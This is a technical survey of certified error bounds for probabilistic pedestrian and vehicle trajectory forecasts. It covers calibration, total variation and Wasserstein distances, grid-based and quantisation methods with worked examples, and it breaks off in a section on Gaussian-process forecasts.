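# Certified bounds on probabilistic trajectory forecasts, and the limits of error bounds that are themselves random

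## What a trajectory forecast says and what could be certified about it

A probabilistic trajectory forecast is a probability distribution over the future positions of a person or vehicle, given what sensors have observed so far. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use these forecasts because they have to commit to a path before they know where the people around them will go. The planner, which is the software that picks the next manoeuvre, uses the forecast to estimate and compare the danger of each manoeuvre. These estimates are only as good as the forecast, so engineers have looked for certificates. A certificate is a proved bound on a specified error under stated assumptions. Several kinds of error can spoil a forecast, and a certificate for one may not bound the others.

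### The forms of a forecast

A probability density over the ground is the fullest description of where a person will be at one moment. *Technical Report for Real-Time Certified Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasting* (Jacobs, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that takes a noisy measurement of a pedestrian's position and velocity and returns a density $\rho_t$ for each of a list of future times $t$. The value $\rho_t(x)$ is the probability per square metre of finding the person near the point $x$ at time $t$, given the measurement. The integral of $\rho_t$ over a patch of road is the probability that the person is on that patch at time $t$. A program can store the density as numbers on a grid. *Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasts from a Handheld Phone* (Safaei, 2026) produces twelve such grids per person, one for every 0.4 seconds up to 4.8 seconds, each covering a 25.6 m square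 with 0.2 m cells.

Other programs draw a set of possible paths at random from a model, perhaps twenty or a thousand of them. The share of paths that enter a patch is an estimate of the patch's probability. Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting*, prefer a formula for the distribution, because planners that use gradients to reduce collision likelihood can work with it directly. An advantage of samples over maps is that each one links a position at 2 seconds to a position at 3 seconds. Safaei's final forecaster produces only maps, so it has no score on the path-based error measures that much of the field reports. With sampling, however, a different draw gives a different estimate, and any error bound calculated from the draw is itself random. Jacobs and colleagues point out this drawback in earlier methods.

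A planner may also make do with a region: a set of positions, together with a claim about how often it contains the person. Coverage is the probability that the region contains the true path. If $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the path leaves the region, the claim is that coverage is at least $1-\delta$. One way to get a region is to cut it out of a density, since the 90% highest-density region is the smallest area that holds 90% of the probability. Another is to take a single predicted position and put a margin around it. In Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, the requirement on the margin $C$ reads

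$$\mathrm{Prob}(R \le C) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $R$ is the distance between the predicted and the actual position, and $C$ comes from the errors on recorded cases.

A region carries the least information of these forms. A 90% region doesn't show where the other 10% of the probability lies, and that may be the part that matters for a car. Twelve regions that each have a 90% chance of containing a person at one moment also do not guarantee a 90% chance of containing the whole walk, because the person can be inside eleven of them and outside the twelfth.

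### The crossing, and the risk of an action

A car travelling at 10 m/s is 30 m from a pedestrian crossing, and a pedestrian stands near the kerb. The car can keep its speed and reach the crossing in 3 seconds, or brake at a moderate 2 m/s² and stop 5 m short of it.

The risk of an action is the probability that the person's position meets the vehicle's footprint (the rectangle of road it covers) at some time within the forecast horizon, if the vehicle takes that action. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, state the same thing for a race car that overtakes another. The planned path $\mathcal{T}_{ego}$ is fixed, the other party's motion is a distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$ over whole paths, and

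$$\Pr(\text{collision}) = \int_{\mathbb{T}_{col}} p(\mathcal{T})\, d\mathcal{T},$$

where $\mathbb{T}_{col}$ is the set of paths along which the two footprints overlap at any time up to the horizon.

Suppose the car is 4.5 m long, so at this speed it covers a given line across the road for 0.45 seconds, starting at 3.0 seconds. Suppose also that the forecast assigns 90% probability to paths that stay on the pavement, 6% to paths that are in the car's lane at both 3.0 and 3.4 seconds, 2% to paths that are in the lane at 3.0 seconds but not at 3.4 (a quick runner), and 2% to paths that enter the lane just before 3.4 seconds. The risk of keeping speed is then 6 + 2 + 2 = 10%. The risk of braking is zero, because none of these paths reaches the place where the car stops.

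The probability of overlap is 8% at 3.0 seconds and 8% again at 3.4 seconds. In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) show that such snapshots do not answer the question "What is the probability of collision within the next three seconds?" Taking the largest snapshot gives 8%, which misses people who have already come and gone. Integrating the snapshots over time gives a quantity in seconds, not a probability. Adding them gives 16%, because the 6% of cases with overlap at both instants are counted twice. The sum is still a safe upper bound by Boole's inequality, though Weiss and Behl find it too cautious for racing. Altendorfer and Wilkmann obtained their own reference values directly, by simulating three million paths from each starting position and recording when each path first crossed the car's boundary.

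With only the two snapshots, the planner can't narrow the risk beyond a range of 8% to 16%. So even perfect maps for each moment don't determine the risk of an action without information linking those moments.

### How many outcomes it takes to test a 10%

Suppose a forecast gives a 10% probability that a pedestrian will step off the pavement, and the pedestrian stays on it. Neither this outcome nor the opposite one would contradict the forecast, since events with a 10% probability do sometimes happen. A single outcome can only refute a stated probability of exactly 0 or 1.

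Even with more data, an individual's risk would be hard to define. Dawid (2014), in *On Individual Risk*, reviews the main interpretations of probability and finds none that makes the risk of one individual entirely unproblematic. On his most workable account, individual risks have essentially unique values only relative to a specified body of information, and typically nobody can compute them. At the crossing, the probability given the pedestrian's position differs from the probability given both position and gaze direction, and neither is more correctly called *the* probability that this person steps out.

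Formal results also limit how well forecast probabilities can be tested. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) proves that when exact inputs never recur, as with street scenes, no procedure can verify a deterministic forecaster's probabilities case by case unless the standard is trivially loose. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) cites Sandroni's 2003 result that if a test of outcomes is guaranteed to pass an expert who knows the true probabilities, some algorithm without that knowledge can pass it too. Disagreement between forecasters is easier to test. If one gives 10% and another gives 30% on the same long run of occasions, counting how often the event happens will show that at least one of them is wrong.

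A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which it gives probability $p$ happen in a fraction $p$ of cases, so checking calibration requires counting outcomes over many cases. If the forecast is 10% at each of 1,000 independent crossings and that figure is right, the number of people who step out will lie between about 81 and 119 in roughly 95% of such batches. A count of 200 would be strong evidence against the forecast. Ten crossings would provide very little evidence, because even if the 10% figure is right, the chance that nobody steps out is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%.

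For positions, the same idea applies to regions, so a 90% region should contain the person 90% of the time. Ivanovic and colleagues count how often the true position falls within one, two and three standard deviations of the forecast. For a calibrated two-dimensional Gaussian, the shares are about 39%, 86% and 99% (the familiar 68% and 95% are for one dimension). Lower shares mean overconfidence. Passing at one level does not imply passing at another. Safaei uses a simple constant-velocity forecast as a baseline on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead recordings of pedestrians. At 4.8 seconds, that forecast's 90% region contained the person 95% of the time, and its 50% region contained them 85% of the time.

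A forecaster can be calibrated and still give little information. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, compare two weather forecasters. The current state of the atmosphere is a number $\mu$, which varies from day to day as a standard normal, and the outcome is normal around $\mu$ with variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows $\mu$ and issues $N(\mu, 1)$. The climatological forecaster ignores it and issues $N(0, 2)$ every day. Both pass the usual calibration check over 10,000 simulated days. They differ in sharpness, meaning how concentrated the forecasts are: a 90% interval is about 3.3 units wide for the ideal forecaster and 4.7 for the climatological one. Gneiting and colleagues recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) attributes the whole difference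 between two such forecasters to the information they condition on.

Suppose 10% of the people who stand at a kerb step out in front of a car. One forecaster gives everyone a 10% chance of stepping out. Another checks which way people face, and gives 40% to the one in five who face the road and 2.5% to the others. Both forecasters are calibrated, and their averages agree ($0.2 \times 40\% + 0.8 \times 2.5\% = 10\%$). But if the car brakes whenever the risk exceeds 5%, it brakes for everyone with the first forecaster and for one person in five with the second. Real forecasts show a similar contrast, though less cleanly. At 4.8 seconds, the baseline's 90% region on the drone recordings had an area of 56.6 m² and coverage of 95%, while the region from Safaei's neural network had an area of 22.8 m² and coverage of 93%.

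A single forecast still cannot be tested on its own. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) proposes that people justify and evaluate policies instead of single actions, though it allows that good calibration in the past gives some reason to trust the next prediction. That approach seems right for a car. The rule "Drive on whenever the forecast risk is below 1%" can be checked, given enough crossings.

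### Where a forecast goes wrong

Any forecast relies on a model that defines an exact distribution and a program that computes it approximately. In Jacobs and colleagues' model, a pedestrian either walks straight or follows one of several direction fields, at an unknown speed from an imperfectly known starting point. The exact forecast is an integral over starting points and speeds. The program replaces the integral with a sum over a grid and cuts off a small amount of probability at the edges, so its answer differs a little from the model's. Their bound addresses only this error from inexact computation. They leave aside detection and tracking of the pedestrian.

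The inputs to a forecast are also noisy. According to Ivanovic and colleagues, most forecasters use only the most likely position and velocity from the perception system and drop its uncertainty estimates, which tends to make the forecasts overconfident. Input errors can also be large and systematic. A phone without a depth sensor locates people on the ground using its height above the floor and the viewing angle to their feet. If the reported height drifts by $\Delta z$ from the true height $h$, every distance is multiplied by $(h + \Delta z)/h$. On one recording, Safaei found a drift of 1.23 m within 90 seconds, which under a fixed-floor rule would have increased distances and speeds by 87%, making a pedestrian 10 m away appear nearly 19 m away.

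The model may also differ from how people behave. The direction fields in Jacobs and colleagues' model keep a pedestrian's speed constant, which is reasonable for someone crossing a campus but poor for someone who waits a second at a kerb and then walks. To account for the model's imprecision, Gaussian noise that grows with time is added to each predicted position. Whether the noise is the right size for people at kerbs depends on how they behave, so a finer grid will not settle it.

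Last, the situation may be unlike the recorded ones. This problem needs a different remedy from model error. If a model is wrong about a familiar kind of crossing, recordings of such crossings can be used to measure the error and widen the region to compensate. Errors measured on those recordings may not be a good guide to an unfamiliar kind of crossing. Safaei's 90% regions contained the person 93% of the time at 4.8 seconds on the test portions of two established datasets, but 86%, 79% and 76% of the time at 1.2, 2.4 and 4.8 seconds on seven new phone recordings. Nobody had labelled true positions in the phone recordings, so Safaei scored the forecasts against the system's own later measurements. Tracking errors and unfamiliar surroundings therefore both contribute to the shortfall, and their effects can't be separated using these scores.

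### How far apart two forecasts are

A statement such as "the computed forecast is close to the model's" needs a measure of distance between distributions. Two are common. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

$$d_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

If one forecast gives 90% to a point on the pavement and 10% to a point in the lane, and another gives 85% and 15% to the same points, the distance is 0.05. For two densities it equals half the integral of their absolute difference. (The total variation of a *function*, which also appears in Jacobs and colleagues' error bound, is something else: how much the function rises and falls over its range.)

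The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W(P,Q) = \inf \mathbb{E}\,\|X - Y\|,$$

where the infimum runs over all ways of pairing a random position $X$ from $P$ with a random position $Y$ from $Q$. If the two points above lie 2 m apart, turning the first forecast into the second means moving 5% of the mass by 2 m, so the distance is 0.10 m.

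The choice of distance matters for safety. A total variation distance of 0.05 means that the probability of any event, including a collision, differs by at most five percentage points between the two forecasts. But total variation does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are. If two forecasts each put all their probability on a single point, and the points are one centimetre apart, their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. Their Wasserstein distance is only 0.01 m. A difference that small is usually harmless, but if the edge of the car's footprint runs between the two points, the probability of a collision is 0 under one forecast and 1 under the other. A planner that relies on a Wasserstein bound therefore needs some spare room around the footprint.

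A total variation bound on each moment's map limits the error in the probability of overlap at that moment, but directly limiting the error in the risk of an action requires a bound on the distribution over whole paths. In the crossing example, both snapshots could be exactly right, at distance zero, and the risk could still be anywhere between 8% and 16%.

### What a certificate can cover

People use "certified" of forecasts for at least four kinds of statement, which take in different errors.

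| Certificate | Example at the crossing | Errors inside the bound | Errors outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | The computed chance of stepping out is within 0.1 percentage points of the model's exact value | Inexact computation | Noisy inputs, wrong model, unfamiliar situation |
| Coverage | The region contains the true path in at least 90% of cases | Computation, input and model errors, as far as the recorded cases contain them | Unfamiliar situation |
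| Input error | If the measured position is off by at most 0.2 m, the forecast moves by at most 0.3 m in Wasserstein distance | Input noise up to the stated size | Larger noise, inexact computation, wrong model, unfamiliar situation |
| Risk | The probability of collision at constant speed is below 1% | Whatever the proof accounts for | Everything else |

A certificate can bound the error in computing a model's forecast. Suppose the model gives the pedestrian a 2% chance of stepping out, and the program provably computes that probability to within 0.1 percentage points. If real people at this kerb step out 10% of the time, the certificate is still true, but a region that leaves out the road contains the person in only 90% of cases instead of the forecast 98%.

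A region can have its stated coverage while the action is still too dangerous. Suppose the region is the pavement and its true coverage is 90%. If that coverage holds for whole paths and the car's footprint stays clear of the region, the risk is at most $\delta$, here 10%. This bound is correct but doesn't help a planner that must keep the risk below 1%. Average coverage also doesn't show which people are at risk. In the previous example, the pavement contains 97.5% of the people who face away from the road but only 60% of those who face it, which gives 90% overall. The pedestrian who is about to cross belongs to the group with 60% coverage.

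A forecaster that ignores its inputs is the easiest to certify against input errors. If it always returns "stays on the pavement", no measurement error can change its output, but it is wrong about everyone who steps out. Another forecaster might switch from "stays" to "walks across" when the measured distance to the kerb falls below half a metre, so an error of one centimetre near that threshold can move the entire forecast by several metres. If the recorded cases contain the same measurement noise, a region sized from those cases can still cover 90% of outcomes, but it will be very large.

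A bound on risk can hold even when all the other bounds fail. If the car brakes and stops 5 m short, it does not hit a pedestrian on the crossing, whatever the chance of the pedestrian stepping out and however well the software computed it. If the car keeps its speed, the risk depends on that chance. A planner that calculates risk from the model's own distribution may get 2% and drive on under a limit of 5% when the true risk is 10%. Proving that the calculation is exact does not lower the true risk.

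## Computing a forecast with an error bound that is certain

A program can approximate a model's forecast by drawing paths at random or by working through a fixed list of starting points and speeds. With a fixed list, the same measurement always produces the same answer, so its error bound does not depend on a random draw. Jacobs and colleagues chose fixed lists in 2017 because they were dissatisfied with earlier pedestrian forecasters, many of which treated a walker as someone heading for a goal. When the designers of those models added traffic signals or continuous positions, they could no longer compute the forecast by formula and turned to sampling. Jacobs and colleagues objected that, with sampling, "the error bounds are themselves random variables". More samples improve accuracy but take time that a moving car may not have.

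They wanted a deterministic bound instead, meaning one that is true whenever its assumptions hold. Their theorem does not quite provide one, but it can with a short repair, though the repair has a drawback. Later work on the same problem has produced bounds that a program can compute numerically.

### From a noisy measurement to a density

The method begins with recordings of people in one fixed scene. A clustering algorithm groups the recorded walks by their endpoints and ignores direction, so walks from a shop to the pavement and from the pavement to the shop end up in the same group. For each group $k$, the program fits a direction field

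$$X_k(x) = (\cos\Theta_k(x),\ \sin\Theta_k(x)),$$

where the angle $\Theta_k$ is a sum of low-degree polynomials in the position $x$, chosen to line up with the directions in which people in the group walked. Every arrow in the field has length 1. A person who follows field $k$ at constant speed $s$ therefore moves according to $dx/dt = sX_k(x)$. A negative $s$ means walking the route backwards.

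When a pedestrian appears, a sensor reports a position and a velocity, each with Gaussian error. The program then takes five steps:

1. It lays a square grid with spacing $\Delta x$ around the measured position, large enough to contain the true starting point with probability $1-\varepsilon_{tol}$.
2. It weights each grid point for each field and speed. The weight is large if a person who stood at that point and walked with velocity $sX_k$ would probably have produced the sensor's readings. If the field points north there and the sensor saw the person heading east, the weight is small.
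3. It moves each grid point along the field for a time $t$. The rule that takes a starting point to its position at time $t$ is the flow of the field.
4. It replaces each moved point with a Gaussian bump, which is the model's noise term and widens as $t$ increases.
5. It adds up the bumps over all grid points, fields and speeds, with the speeds $\Delta s$ apart, then adds the forecast for people who walk straight and rescales the total to 1.

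The program moves the points using one computation per field and grid point, which covers all speeds and all forecast times because walking at speed $s$ for $t$ seconds leads to the same place as walking at speed 1 for $st$ seconds. This is faster than following every field at every speed. The list of speeds grows with the forecast time, from three entries at the first time step (top speed backwards, standing still and top speed forwards) to 21 at the tenth.

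According to Jacobs and colleagues, the result differs from the model's exact density by an error of order $\Delta s + \Delta x + \varepsilon_{tol}$. They also claim that the error from the grid stays constant in time, which they call remarkable because many numerical methods for similar equations accumulate error exponentially.

### What the experiments measured

Jacobs and colleagues tested the new forecaster on 142 trajectories from four scenes of the Stanford Drone Dataset. It took 0.00443 seconds per frame on 18 processor cores. Social-LSTM, a recurrent neural network for predicting pedestrians, took 0.0134 seconds, and an older goal-directed forecaster took 0.0706. They scored each forecast by how well it distinguished places people went from places they did not, and by the geometric distance between the forecast and the actual path. On the distance measure, Social-LSTM did well at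 short times, the new forecaster did best at intermediate times, and the goal-directed forecaster did best at long times. However, the goal-directed forecaster's code required each person's final position as an input.

None of these experiments evaluates the error bound, because each compares a forecast with what people did, which mixes errors in the model with errors in computing it. To test the bound, one would keep the model fixed, make the grid finer, and record how much the density changes. Jacobs and colleagues report no such test and no numerical value for the bound. Describing the error as "of order $\Delta x$" doesn't supply a value, because the error could be $\Delta x$ or a thousand times $\Delta x$.

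### Is the grid error constant in time?

The claim of a small and constant error draws on two different distances, and neither has both properties.

Before adding the Gaussian bumps, the program replaces a smooth density of starting points with point masses on a grid. Jacobs and colleagues measure the difference in the $L^1$ norm, which is twice the total variation distance. The event that the person stands exactly on a grid point has probability 0 under the smooth density and probability 1 under the point masses. The total variation distance is therefore 1 and the $L^1$ distance is 2, the largest value possible, however fine the grid. They are right that a flow leaves the $L^1$ distance unchanged, because it moves both distributions by the same one-to-one rule, but this means the error stays at 2.

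In the Wasserstein distance, a finer grid does help. Take a uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1, divide the interval into $N$ equal cells, and put a mass of $1/N$ at the middle of each. A point in a cell of width $1/N$ lies on average $1/(4N)$ from the middle, so the Wasserstein distance is $1/(4N)$. With 100 cells it is 0.0025. Now let everything move according to $dx/dt = \lambda x$. This flow multiplies every position by $e^{\lambda t}$, and therefore every gap between positions, so the distance at time $t$ is

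$$\frac{e^{\lambda t}}{4N}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$ per second, it is more than seven times as large after four seconds as at the start.

Unlike $dx/dt = \lambda x$, the fields in the pedestrian model have unit speed, but neighbours can still move apart. If a field divides around a flower bed, two people who start 5 cm apart can end up on opposite sides of it. The gap between them can grow no faster than twice their walking speed, which is 2.8 m/s for people walking at 1.4 m/s. The Lipschitz constant of the motion, $L$, gives a tighter limit. It is the greatest rate at which velocity changes from one place to another, and a gap that starts at $d$ is at most $d\,e^{Lt}$ at time $t$.

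### A repair, and what it costs

Smoothing can turn a small Wasserstein distance into a small $L^1$ distance. Take two Gaussians with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction and with means $d$ apart. Their total variation distance equals the probability that a standard normal variable falls within $d/(2\sigma)$ of zero. This is an area under the bell curve of width $d/\sigma$ and of height at most $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the total variation distance is at most $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The $L^1$ distance is twice that:

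$$\|\mathcal N(a,\sigma^2 I) - \mathcal N(b,\sigma^2 I)\|_{L^1} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{d}{\sigma}, \qquad d = \|a-b\|.$$

This is enough to bound the grid error for one field and one speed. Match every possible starting point with the grid point of its own cell. The two are at most half a cell's diagonal apart, which is $r = \Delta x/\sqrt2$. After the flow they are at most $r e^{Lt}$ apart, and after smoothing with a bump of deviation $\sigma_t$ they contribute at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\; r e^{Lt}/\sigma_t$. If the square leaves out at most $\varepsilon_{tol}$ of the probability, cutting it off and rescaling adds at most $2\varepsilon_{tol}$. Altogether,

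$$\text{grid error at time } t \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{r\,e^{Lt}}{\sigma_t} + 2\varepsilon_{tol},$$

provided that each grid point carries the exact probability of its cell. Jacobs and colleagues use the density's value at the grid point instead. (Their formula also omits the cell's area, without which the weights do not form a probability.) Using that value adds another error of order $\Delta x$, but one that doesn't grow with time.

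At any fixed time after the start, the error shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing, as they claimed, but it isn't constant over time. Their procedure for fitting the bumps suggests a deviation that grows in proportion to time, $\sigma_t = \kappa t$. The bound then varies as $e^{Lt}/t$, which is very large just after the start, falls until $t = 1/L$ and then rises. Suppose the grid spacing is 10 cm, $L$ is 0.3 per second, $\kappa$ is 0.15 m/s, and the loss at the edges is negligible. The bound in total variation is then 25 percentage points at 1 second, 15 at 3.3 seconds and 26 at 8 seconds. Those bounds are large for a planner that has to distinguish a 1% risk from a 5% risk. A spacing of 1 cm would reduce them tenfold, but the grid would need a hundred times as many points.

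The smoothing also limits the error from summing over speeds, because a small change in speed moves the centre of a bump only slightly. But at the first time step, $\Delta s$ is as large as the top speed, so an error of order $\Delta s$ need not be small.

The theorem does not account for two further sources of error. First, it assumes the exact flow, but the program follows the fields with a finite-difference scheme, which adds its own error. Second, it bounds the joint probability of the future position and the sensor reading, but a planner needs the probability of the position *given* the reading. To get that, the program divides by the total probability $Z$ of the reading, which can turn an $L^1$ error of $e$ into an error of $2e/Z$. The guarantee is therefore weaker for improbable readings, where $Z$ is small, such as when someone runs where the model predicts strolling.

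The discussion above concerns the theorem in the technical report. The abstract of the journal version, *Real-Time Certified Probabilistic Pedestrian Forecasting* (Jacobs, Hughes and colleagues, 2017), covers speed and forecast quality. It doesn't mention an error bound, though the title includes the word "certified".

### Quantise, move, and add up the errors

Another option is to use the Wasserstein distance from the start and track the stretching. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, develop this approach for any system that moves in discrete steps, $x_{t+1} = f(x_t, \omega_t)$, where $x_t$ is the state (positions and velocities, for example) and $\omega_t$ is random noise.

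The program first quantises the distribution by dividing the space into regions, picking one location in each, and moving all of a region's probability to that location. If each point is assigned to its nearest location, the Wasserstein distance between the original and quantised distributions equals the average distance the probability moved. The program can calculate this average with a formula for Gaussian, uniform and several other distributions. The final bound is deterministic because the program never uses sampling.

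Next, the program applies $f$ to each location. With 100 locations this takes 100 evaluations, and the result is exact for the quantised distribution. If $L$ now denotes the largest factor by which one step of $f$ can stretch a distance, a distribution that was within $\theta$ of the true one before quantisation gives an error of at most

$$L\,(\theta + \theta_d)$$

after the step, where $\theta_d$ is the quantisation error. The program then quantises again for the next step, and $\theta$ is no longer zero, because the approximation has inherited an error from the step before.

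If $q$ stands for the error that each step adds, the errors satisfy $e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + q$. Starting from zero, this gives

$$e_t \le q\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{t-1}) = q\,\frac{1-L^t}{1-L}.$$

If $q = 0.01$ and $L = 0.9$, the bound is 0.065 after ten steps and never exceeds $0.01/(1-0.9) = 0.1$, because each step shrinks the old errors before adding a new one. If $L = 1.1$ instead, the bound is 0.159 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty. Figueiredo and colleagues prove that when a system is contracting, meaning $L$ is below 1, the error bound converges to a finite value as the forecast gets longer.

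Pedestrian motion isn't usually contracting. Suppose a person walks along a line at constant velocity and the forecast advances in steps of 0.4 seconds. Each step adds 0.4 times the velocity to the position and leaves the velocity unchanged, so an error in velocity carries into the position at every step. If a metre and a metre per second count as equal units, an error can grow by a factor of at most $L \approx 1.22$ in one step. Over twelve steps, or 4.8 seconds, the step-by-step rule multiplies an initial error by $1.22^{12}$, about 10.8. The true worst case is 5.0, because the error that grows most in one step is not in the direction that grows most in the next. Figueiredo and colleagues mention analysing several steps together as future work, which in this example could lower the factor from 10.8 to 5.0. A model in which people converge on a doorway could be contracting, at least until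 they reach the door.

A single factor $L$ for the whole space is often too pessimistic. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, has a maximum slope of 0.25 at zero, but a factor of 0.13 is enough around the location 5 because the curve is nearly flat there. If $f$ has a limited range, the program can also replace the slope with a cap equal to the width of the range, since two outputs cannot differ by more than that. The algorithm used by Figueiredo and colleagues starts with the steepest locations and replaces slopes with caps as long as the total bound falls. Caps help most where the function is steep and the probability is low.

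The bound can still be loose. Suppose $f$ doubles east–west distances and reduces north–south distances to a tenth. If the error in the distribution runs north–south, the step shrinks it to a tenth. But the program tracks only the size of the error, not its direction, so it has to allow for doubling, and the bound is twenty times too large.

### How tight are the Wasserstein bounds?

Figueiredo and colleagues ran three systems for fifty steps: a small neural-network layer, the Mountain Car (a textbook control problem about a car in a valley) and a set of four linked water tanks. They used the 2-Wasserstein distance, which takes the root mean square distance instead of the average and is never smaller than the ordinary version. For comparison, they estimated the actual distance from 500,000 simulated samples.

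| System | Step | Estimated distance | Bound with a single factor $L$ | Bound with local slopes and caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-network layer | 1 | 0.012 | 0.202 | 0.121 |
| | 10 | 0.010 | 0.345 | 0.160 |
| | 50 | 0.010 | 0.356 | 0.160 |
| Mountain Car | 1 | 0.026 | 0.063 | 0.055 |
| | 10 | 0.076 | 99.0 | 3.00 |
| | 50 | 0.068 | $1.1\times10^{14}$ | 3.18 |
| Water tanks | 1 | 0.082 | 0.152 | 0.152 |
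| | 10 | 0.077 | 0.517 | 0.517 |
| | 50 | 0.077 | 0.479 | 0.479 |

The approximations are much more accurate than the proofs can establish. At step ten, the better bound is about 7 times the estimated distance for the tanks, 16 times for the neural-network layer and 40 times for the Mountain Car. Using local slopes doesn't improve the bound for the tanks because that system is linear and has the same slopes everywhere.

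The Mountain Car example shows what happens without contraction. With a single factor, the bound roughly doubles at every step. Local slopes and caps hold it near 3, and Figueiredo and colleagues present this as a success because the bound converges. But the Mountain Car function confines both coordinates to the range from −0.5 to 1.2, before a small shift and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The diagonal of that square is 2.4, so two distributions of this kind can hardly be more than 2.5 apart. The bound of 3 is correct, but a smaller one can be stated without running the program, so the certificate adds no information from the seventh step onwards.

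The number of locations is a further limit. With a uniform grid, the proof requires a number that grows as $(1/\epsilon)^d$ for an error of $\epsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, so halving the error in four dimensions takes sixteen times as many locations. Describing one pedestrian's position and velocity already takes four dimensions, and describing two people who react to each other takes eight. Placing locations where the probability is high lowers the bound. On a four-dimensional test function, 1,000 locations placed this way gave a bound of 0.21, and 1,000 evenly spaced ones gave 0.62.

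### When the noise itself is uncertain

*Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise* (Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti, 2025) treats systems of the form $x_{t+1} = f(x_t) + \omega_t$. Because the noise is added, the program can quantise only the state and leave the noise as a Gaussian. The function $f$ then maps each state location to the centre of a Gaussian, and the forecast is a weighted mixture of these Gaussians. The program therefore doesn't have to combine every state location with every noise location.

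They also allow for the possibility that the noise distribution is wrong. Suppose its true form lies within Wasserstein distance $\theta_\omega$ of the assumed one. Every step then adds $\theta_\omega$ to the error, and for a contracting system with quantisation error at most $\epsilon$ the bound settles at no more than

$$\frac{\theta_\omega}{1-L} + \frac{L\,\epsilon}{1-L}.$$

More locations reduce $\epsilon$ but do not affect $\theta_\omega$. The published results follow this rule closely. For the water tanks, the matrix that Figueiredo and colleagues give has $L \approx 0.75$, so raising $\theta_\omega$ from 0.01 to 0.1 should raise the bound after twenty steps by about 0.35. Adams and colleagues report an increase from 0.393 to 0.748. For a neural network trained to imitate a pendulum, the same change raised the bound from 0.61 to 2.49, an increase of about 21 times the added noise error.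 This is as expected after twenty steps if $L$ is just above 1, so that earlier errors persist.

In a contracting system, the effect of starting errors shrinks over time, while new noise errors enter at every step. For the tanks, increasing the uncertainty about the starting distribution a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1, changed the final bound by at most 0.001.

A bound of $\theta$ guarantees that the true mean position lies within $\theta$ of the computed mean. In one example, Adams and colleagues use this to conclude that the mean never enters an obstacle. This is a weak form of safety, because the mean can avoid an obstacle even when much of the probability passes through it.

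### Total variation bounds for mixtures

A related method keeps to total variation and avoids the stretching. *Uncertainty Propagation in Stochastic Systems via Mixture Models with Error Quantification* (Figueiredo, Patane and colleagues, 2025) also divides the space into regions with one representative point each. If the system is at a point $x$, noise spreads its next position over a distribution $T_x$. The method treats every state in a region as if it were at the representative point, then mixes the resulting distributions, weighting each by the probability of its region.

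The error after a step is at most the error before it plus the error that this approximation introduces. The old error is not multiplied by a factor $L$, because applying the same random motion to two distributions cannot increase the total variation distance between them, even if the system drives outcomes apart. For example, if the distributions differ by at most 0.05 on every event before the step, they differ by at most 0.05 on every event after it. With a new error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 0.1 after ten steps, whether the system is contracting or unstable.

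The noise makes this possible. For Gaussian noise, the new error depends on the distance between $f(x)$ and $f$ of the representative point, divided by the standard deviation, as in the repair of the pedestrian theorem. But the pedestrian model moves points along a deterministic flow for the entire time $t$ and smooths once at the end. All the stretching happens before the smoothing, which is why $e^{Lt}$ appears in the repaired bound. When noise enters at every step, the program has to account for only one step of stretching at a time.

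Keeping the error bound small takes more computation when there is little noise. For one step of an unstable two-dimensional system, a mixture of 121 Gaussians gave a bound of 0.020 when the noise variance was 1. At a variance of 0.001, a mixture of about the same size gave a bound of 0.471, and getting back to 0.020 took 127,220 Gaussians. The computing time grows with the square of the number of Gaussians.

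The most relevant test for road traffic uses a Dubins car, a simple model of a vehicle that moves at constant speed and steers. The bound on total variation distance was 0.028 after the first step and 0.198 after the fifth. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach 1 after about 24 steps and be uninformative, because the total variation distance between any two distributions is at most 1. With the same number of evenly spaced regions, the bound was already 0.99 at the first step, too high to be useful. In another example, the probability of being in an unsafe area at the sixth step was estimated by simulation as 38.0%, and the certified upper limit was 42.1%.

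Adams and colleagues criticise total variation bounds because they become uninformative after only a few steps. That is fair for contracting systems, where a Wasserstein bound can settle while a total variation bound keeps rising. For an unstable system with substantial noise, however, a Wasserstein bound that grows like $1.1^t$ eventually exceeds a total variation bound that grows linearly. Pedestrian forecasts probably belong with the unstable systems, because people's paths spread out, their movement is considerably noisy, and the forecast covers only a few seconds. Total variation also limits errors in event probabilities directly, so it looks like the better starting point for pedestrians, though neither group tested a pedestrian model.

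### A tube around the predicted path

Some forecasters learn the motion $f$ from data as a Gaussian process, which returns a Gaussian for each input, with a larger variance far from the training examples. To forecast several steps ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the next input. That input is then a distribution, and the output is no longer Gaussian. The usual approach, moment matching, approximates this output with a Gaussian. It gives no error bound, and it merges two possible routes into one broad Gaussian.

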